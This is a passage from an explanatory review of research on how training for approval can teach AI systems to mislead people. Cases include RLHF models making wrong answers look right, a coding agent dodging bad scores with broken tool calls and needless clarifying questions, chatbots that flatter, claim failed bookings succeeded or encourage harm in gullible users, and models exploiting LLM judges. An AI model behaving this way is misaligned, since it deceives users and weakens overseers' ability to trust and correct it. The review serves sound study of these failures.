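*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks with known answers to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, a model got a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Several people with no time limit had already settled the right answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a coding puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

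The researchers trained a small model for each task to imitate good examples, then trained it again to win approval. Having a person judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used substitutes for human approval as the reward. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, which predict people's judgements. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they first observed that their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle.

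People then judged outputs from before and after the second round of training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
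|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. Readers who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward gave the wrong verdict more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

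Evaluators worked at least as hard on the later version. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later one (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each of the three set-ups, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. But three minutes isn't enough to read a 5,000-token passage properly, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. With an hour each, they might have caught many more of the mistakes.

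### How wrong answers came to look right

Before the approval training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had flaws that were easy to spot. In one, the model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After the training, it usually defended one answer throughout, and the logical gaps in its arguments were harder to spot.

Both versions made up evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access journals, the later version produced made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The later version was also better at picking quotations. In one story, the Belphins are robots, but the model generated an argument that they were an alien race, supported by passages from the story. The evaluator thought it had provided the evidence needed. Checking whether the quotations were in the story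 would not have exposed the mistake.

The programs that failed also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. For one puzzle, the later version's program passed all the tests that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The later version also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

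Wen and colleagues found that people believed the later model's wrong answers more often. They did not count the false statements in the arguments, so their results don't show whether the model made more of them.

As a control, the researchers trained models on correctness, rewarding right answers to the reading questions and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong outputs misled people far less often than after the approval training. The programmers also became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts more closely. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce misleading outputs. But the readers were often unsure, because the reward didn't depend on how well the reading model argued for its answers. If the maintenance agent learned only from whether its repairs worked, it could similarly become good at choosing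 repairs but remain bad at explaining them.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model trained to write flawed code on cue, and it separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. The model may have had no internal marker for wrong programs, or the probe may have been too simple to find one.

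### A reward that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training set-up produced much of this result. When they reran the reading task with the original code, their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They traced this to the inputs. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, labelled 86–88% as lacking enough information to settle the questions. The model couldn't learn to answer such questions correctly. The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story.

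In the notation used for the manager, these reward models had no $z(w)$, that is, no view of the world to compare with the explanation, so a true argument could score higher than a false one only by sounding better.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a repaired version with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on something about the older model or its instructions.

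The critique is also incomplete, because it did not retest the task-specific reward or repeat the study with people. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how often a hurried reader would have approved them. On the programming task, the original code cut off roughly 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

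*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend both choices. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long document.

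That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the set-up as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues are right that this weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such large effects. The human results still hold for the models Wen and colleagues trained, because the evaluators had the whole passage and still approved more wrong answers. Together, the two studies fit the condition for accurate explanations fairly well. Training produced better-sounding arguments when the source of the reward couldn't check them against the story, and more right answers when it could.

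Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products, where the feedback came from users instead of paid annotators.

### Training a model to persuade

Political persuasion offers a more direct test, because researchers can measure how far opinions move and separately check whether the claims were true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, they used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

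Extra training for persuasion made some of these models as much as 51% more persuasive. If an ordinary conversation moved opinions by 6 points, a 51% increase would bring that to about 9. Instructions on how to argue raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these methods to matter more than larger models or arguments tailored to the individual.

Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made their claims less accurate. Unlike in the reading task, the researchers measured the accuracy of what the models said.

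The reason is less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods worked by drawing on the models' ability to retrieve information quickly and use it strategically. False claims may persuade better than true ones because a model can shape them to fit the argument. Or a model that makes more claims may simply get more of them wrong, even if the wrong ones don't make it more persuasive. In the first case, a maintenance agent would lose acceptances by being truthful, but in the second it could drop its least reliable claims and still convince the manager.

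These models were also explicitly meant to persuade. Ordinary chatbot training rewards several things, usually including accuracy, so accuracy could fall much less in a typical product.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compares how well AI and 56 competitive debaters persuade people. Each debater had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours on average.

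The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), for a total effect of about 12.9 points. These figures measure opinion change, not whether the AI's claims were more or less accurate than the debaters'. But the gap suggests that a trained system may still easily convince a manager who has learned to resist a good human advocate.

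### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' "love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to Meta AI's replies. Users give one to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, although that correlation doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

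The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. They counted any reply without a heart as a negative example, even though most satisfied users would not have left one. They combined this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Users then tried the three versions in a randomised test, with at least a million prompts for each.

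| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

In absolute terms, the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000.

The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to have one. Training therefore rewarded saying goodbye, although the hearts mostly reflected that the conversation had ended well. The aggressive version sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another, and a version trained on hearts replied to a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions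 as the baseline.

However, goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. Even if adding a goodbye really does double a reply's chance of a heart, the aggressive version said "bye" in only about 2.1% more of its replies. That would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. Han and colleagues describe the most visible change as a more positive, bubbly tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Goodbyes were an easy symptom to count, but someone who monitored only that word would have missed most of what the training did.

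Their remedy was to try several weights and keep the one that did little harm. With the moderate weight, they saw no strings of repeated farewells, and the helpfulness score fell by about 4% instead of 16%, but goodbyes still nearly tripled. They also propose, but did not test, a stricter rule that would reward predicted hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. That should allow a goodbye when a conversation is over and discourage it after a greeting.

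This is mainly evidence of a change in style. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to be useful only for tone. They reported no comparison of the three versions' accuracy. The lower helpfulness score could reflect more mistakes, or just less useful chatter.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

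The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably added to the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a shorter explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

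OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the ratings, so we can't say how much of the change came from them. Meta's experiment is better evidence on that point because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response when it decided to release the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

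A trial that measures whether users like a model can't reliably detect a fault that users like. If training has raised approval by making replies more agreeable, the fault will show up in the trial as an improvement. The expert testers were useful because they judged whether the model behaved as the company intended, rather than whether they liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release when such judgements are unfavourable, even if user trials look good, and to testing for sycophancy.

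This episode seems to have involved more than style because, unlike a warmer greeting, telling someone that a reckless plan is sound gives them a false assessment. OpenAI published no figures on factual accuracy, so the size of any loss of accuracy is unknown.

### Accepting code with a keystroke

Coding assistants have an unusually clear acceptance signal. As a programmer types, the assistant suggests a continuation, and she presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company Cursor trains on these keystrokes. Its system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

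The assistant can also show nothing, which is often best, since a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $r$ points, a rejected one costs $c$ points, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, a suggestion is worth showing when

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{r+c}.$$

Cursor's example uses $r = 0.75$ and $c = 0.25$, which puts the threshold at 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, a suggestion scores 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 points on average. At 10%, it scores −0.15, so the assistant does better by staying quiet. With equal points for acceptance and rejection, the threshold would be 50%. With no penalty for rejection, it would be zero, and the assistant would make a suggestion at every opportunity. Jain and colleagues say the real reward also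 depends on the length of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method adjusts the assistant's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state of the code, $a$ is what the assistant shows and $R$ is the reward. In plain terms, each suggestion becomes more likely if it earned points and less likely if it lost them. The average has to come from suggestions that the current version of the assistant made. Once the assistant changes, yesterday's keystrokes describe how people reacted to a different policy, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

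The resulting assistant made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the assistant had mostly learned to leave out suggestions they would have rejected.

This is one of the better uses of acceptance as a reward. Like the teacher with the card in the spacebar experiment, the programmer knows what she was about to write, so her keystroke is good evidence of what she intended but weaker evidence that the code works. A suggestion that matches what she meant to type but contains a subtle bug earns the same reward as a correct one, and Cursor's post gives no figures on bugs.

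### Short suggestions and long comments

The choice of what to count can change the result considerably. GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on that rate can favour many short, simple suggestions.

Acceptance rate can favor suggestions that save little work. Suppose programmers accept a closing bracket 60% of the time and a ten-line function 30% of the time. The bracket has the higher acceptance rate, but it saves one keystroke, while the function could save several minutes. GitHub therefore started counting the characters that programmers accept and then keep in their code. It reports that a newer model had 20% more of these characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Before release, GitHub also runs suggested code against tests to check whether it works,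 regardless of whether programmers like it.

Rewarding length caused a different problem. An early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, the notes in a program that explain what the code does. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary commentary. The reward had changed the amount of explanation, but GitHub doesn't say whether the comments were accurate.

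### Questions that avoid a bad score

Cursor has extended its method from single suggestions to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes Composer's environment in use as including both the computer and the person who oversees and directs Composer. This treats the person in much the same way as the construction for the water company's manager. The computer is easy to simulate but the person isn't, so Cursor trains Composer on real users' reactions and can release a new version about every five hours.

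In a randomised comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether the programmer accepts it at first, because the programmer has had time to run the code. But an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first was to issue a broken tool call (a command to read a file or run a program) on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls from the training data, so these failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples.

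The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. If an edit that lasts earns 1 point and one that the user undoes loses 1, an edit with a 40% chance of lasting has an expected score of −0.2, while asking a question scores 0. Composer learned to put off work that someone had asked it to do, for the same reason that the Tab assistant learned to stay quiet. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

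Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done, and that each attempt then works like a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as a command that doesn't run. A clarifying question is harder to recognize as reward hacking, because a careful assistant would ask one too, and the user can't easily tell that the agent would have asked it however clear the request was.

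The question can also misrepresent the agent's reasons. A programmer who gets a clarifying question will assume that her request was ambiguous, and may spend time rewording it. If the policy asked because the edit was likely to lose it points, her assumption is false even if the question is reasonable, and the implied explanation is unfaithful in the sense used for the maintenance agent. Of the changes these companies report in their coding assistants, this is the clearest case of training affecting the accuracy of what a system conveys. Checking its statements for accuracy would probably not have revealed this.

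## What happens when a model of the person replaces the person?

Training on real reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, requires a product with many users, but the water company has only one site manager. Even a small experiment can use 76,800 answers in a single training run, and at twenty a day she would need more than ten years to judge them. So designers mostly train agents against a stakeholder model, a program that predicts how a person would respond.

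A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. The designer fits a scoring function $r$ so that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

If $r$ gives one explanation 2 points and another 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. During the agent's training, the score from $r$ replaces the reward $R$.

A simulated user, like the one in the customer-service test τ-bench, takes over more of the manager's role. It is usually a language model given a persona and a goal, and its replies play the part of $\pi_H$. The reward may come from a separate check, such as whether the right entry ended up in a database, or from the simulated user's own rating. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how rewards have developed along with simulated users, from a single signal of task success to dedicated reward models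 for vague or emotional users.

A model judge is a language model that grades the agent's answer against a reference answer or a list of criteria, and its grade also becomes the reward. Nobody has to fit the judge to people's ratings first, so its standards may come entirely from its general training and its instructions.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose the maintenance agent writes several drafts of an explanation, and a reward model scores each one out of 10. One draft in ten is good. The manager would give a good draft 8 and any other draft 5. The reward model predicts her score correctly for 98% of drafts but gives the other 2% a 10, regardless of quality. The agent submits the draft with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

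| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the chosen draft | Average score the manager would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.3 |

With ten drafts, picking the highest-scoring one usually helps, because there is often a good draft and rarely a misread one. With a hundred, the chance of at least one misread draft is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, and a misread draft always gets the highest score. With a thousand, the agent might as well submit a draft at random. The reward model is equally accurate in every row, and its errors favour bad drafts no more than good ones, but picking the highest score is enough to favour overrated drafts. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds, because it makes whatever scored well more common.

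Better data can fix this. If the company showed the manager the top-scoring drafts, added her verdicts to the training data and got the misreading rate down to 0.1%, she would give the best of a hundred drafts a 7.7.

### Which errors an agent finds

An agent can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a model judge as the only source of reward. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers that contained no mathematics at all. For each type of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the untrained model produced it, $\hat p$, and how often the judge accepted it, $\text{FPR}$ (the false-positive rate). With $N$ answers per training step, that type earns about

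$$N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}$$

rewards per step at the start. With 256 answers per step, a type that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards. One that makes up 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time earns about one, so training should find the first type sooner even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the type with the highest predicted rewards. A prediction based on the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right type in only 6.

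A more accurate judge isn't necessarily safer. One judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy and another with 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept some worthless answers far more often, in one case on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. On an easy problem, several of the others are right and also earn the reward, so a worthless answer that fools the judge gains little. On a hard problem, it may be the only one rewarded, and training then reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly. The maintenance agent would have a similar reason to learn tricks on the faults it can't diagnose.

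These runs don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had to plant the worthless answers. On its own, the model produced only 19 in 174,760. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the problem arising by accident, when a model collapsed into giving short, empty answers that a judge kept marking as correct.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in the judge instead. They treat a judge's score $J$ as a sum,

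$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is what the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. In each run they added a bonus of 0.5 for one harmless-looking feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or praise for the answer itself. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. Its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

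Training without a bonus raised the model's result on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model generally found a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. It found one such bias in 68 steps, but took 478 to find a bias towards a feature that good answers tended to lack. A designer should therefore worry most about flaws that resemble good work, which are also the hardest to notice. The score without the bonus also came from a language model, so it only approximates quality.

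Checking an LLM judge against people helps only if the check is broad enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until 80% of its verdicts matched human labels. On the full set of 54 repositories, only 51.9% matched.

### Simulated users who are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 real people on τ-bench. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated agents' success rates. Their feedback was uniformly positive, whereas real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. An agent trained on such simulated users would have little chance to learn what annoys people.

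Part of the reason is that most simulated users are ordinary chatbots, which developers train to be cooperative and clear. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations, with 13 patterns of behaviour taken from real users. Agents trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. This is good evidence that what the agents learned carries over to other simulators, but it doesn't show how they would do with people.

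Developers also disagree about what a good simulator should reproduce. The usual method trains it to match a real person's reply, although that person could have replied in many other ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward replies that a model judge can't distinguish from the real user's. This allows for variety, but the simulator could learn to exploit the judge's errors, and the agent could learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *KnowSim* (2026) focuses on what the user knows and updates this knowledge after every turn, much as $P_H$ updates the manager. Its developers compare it with real people, including some who took tests before and after a mathematics session, so they can measure learning as well as satisfaction.

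An agent won't necessarily exploit a weak simulator. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), assistants learned to ask users about details missing from a request. They could have exploited the simulated user by asking broad questions that made it reveal several details at once. A language model was used to audit 667 answers for each of two assistants. In this audit, the simulated user volunteered only 1% to 3% of the details, and the assistants got the rest by asking for them. Between 20% and 31% of answers revealed two or more hidden details, so the assistants may have gained a little from broad questions.

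### When the model is right about the person

In all these cases, the stakeholder model differs from the person. But a model that predicted the manager perfectly would also predict that she accepts 90% of bad plans when the explanation is polished. An agent trained against this model would learn to write polished explanations, just as it would if trained on her actual answers.

More of her answers won't help, because they would only confirm that polish wins her approval. The gap is now between the manager's judgments and the truth, and closing it requires other data, such as the crews' findings or her verdicts after seeing the bearings herself.

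The two problems can look the same because in both, the score goes up and the explanations get no better. One way to tell them apart is to show the manager the highest-scoring explanations. If she dislikes them, the stakeholder model is wrong about her. If she likes them and the pumps keep failing, the model is right about her and the explanations are misleading her.

### Training on users who can be fooled

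Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process with new conversations.

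They built four kinds of situation, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts:

- In the therapy conversations, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- In the booking conversations, users wanted a flight, hotel or ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and were happier with the chatbot if they went ahead.
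- In the political conversations, users liked to hear their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot encouraged violence and theft, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. When bookings failed, it told users they had gone through or asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The results were similar with a different family of models, including one more than three times as large.

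Not all users would probably reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users responding this way. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful habits in the susceptible 2% and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

To see why, suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9 and lowers everyone else's from 8 to 2.

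| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages nobody | 7.92 |
| Encourages everybody | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 8.02 |

The targeted policy has the highest average, but only by 0.1 points. Training can still find it because the difference is 5 points in conversations with susceptible users. Someone who monitors only the overall average would see almost no difference.

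In another experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue in their profiles was their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. When the opening messages gave no clue, it used the conversation to sort users, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

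### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell very little. But the chatbot did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Even without the added safety examples, those tests often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores were no different from before training.

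The other safeguard was a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, that removed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often failed to remove these conversations, although the error was visible in its input and its instructions classed hiding errors as deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to give them from borderline conversations that the judge classified as harmless.

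When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning. If training on ratings produced the reply, the stated reason doesn't faithfully explain it, even if it sounds sincere.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-up is unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails. The meaning of the results depends on whether real people give ratings like these. If nobody does, the chatbot exploited an error in the simulated users, and more realistic ones would solve the problem. The researchers argue that some people surely do and that 2% of users is enough, in which case more realistic simulated users would teach the chatbot the same behaviour. Their argument seems right for the booking conversations, because users can't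 penalise an error they can't see. It is less certain for the therapy conversations, because nobody has measured how many people would reward such replies. Paid annotators should be harder to target, since a model usually knows nothing about the person rating it, although Wen and colleagues found that training for approval can teach a model to mislead human evaluators too.

### A report of the facts, or of what a person would believe

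An agent that fools a person may still represent the truth internally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train such an agent to report what it knows. Their report, from the Alignment Research Center, has become the standard statement of the problem.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many plans for operating the vault's machinery. For each one, a predictor predicts what the security camera would show, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to a person. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the picture would be there.

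The designer therefore adds a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the answers only in cases they understand, so the designer trains the reporter on those and hopes that it will also answer honestly in the others. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
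- A human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from it, and gives that as its answer.

When people understand the case, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer, so training doesn't favour either. They differ only when the video misleads people, which are the cases the designer can't label. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if 20 of a thousand training questions are labelled wrongly, the direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and agrees with all thousand.

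Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to chatbots. A chatbot that learned to say whatever its questioner would believe would also say "yes" if asked whether it was honest. When the manager asks the maintenance agent if the bearing is worn, the agent can likewise tell the truth or say what she would believe, and she would accept either answer.

### Why better labels may not be enough

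Training on labels from cases that fool people would penalize a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer, but not one that simulated an extremely careful observer. To collect these labels, a person could operate the vault, try to trick the observers and then record what really happened. A simulated observer who checked for every trick a person could think of would get these cases right, but would still fail on a trick that depended on physics nobody understands.

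Designers could also use AI assistants to teach people more about the world. Christiano and colleagues object that a predictor may learn some things from data far more efficiently than anyone could explain them. Better labels would rule out a reporter that simulates a less informed person, but the reporter could still simulate the best-informed person available to the designer and miss whatever that person couldn't know.

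The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main type.

One proposal was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers without making them any truer. Another proposal was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, but the reporter could help by hiding a code in its choice of words.

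A third proposal is to penalise answers that change abruptly when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, and on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. But the designer has to use the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world has changed. If that state is something like a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to the list but a large change in the world it describes, and the penalty would then fall on honest answers.

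These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. The centre rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, because it wants one that would still work for systems much more capable than people. Christiano and colleagues still find it plausible that simple training would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating that may be the easiest way to answer.

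Some experimental evidence supports this hope. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that patterns in their internal activity track the truth. It proposes training a model under oversight of varying strength, telling it each time how strong the oversight is, and then asking it in use for an answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. But the model would have to generalize to an evaluator it had not encountered in training, and it might report what a very careful person would believe instead of the truth, which is the original problem again.

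### Using a model of beliefs to interpret feedback

Lang and colleagues showed that a model of what the manager believes can also help a designer interpret her ratings. If she praises a repair because she wrongly thinks the leak is fixed, her praise is still good evidence that she likes fixed leaks. Lang and Forré (2025) build a more general theory on this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

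They describe what happened in an episode $\xi$ by a list of features, such as "the repair is complete" or "there is a leak". Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\varepsilon_i(o)$ how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing $o$, and $R_i$ how much she values it. The true value of the episode and the rating she gives are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i \quad\text{and}\quad G_O(o) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\, R_i.$$

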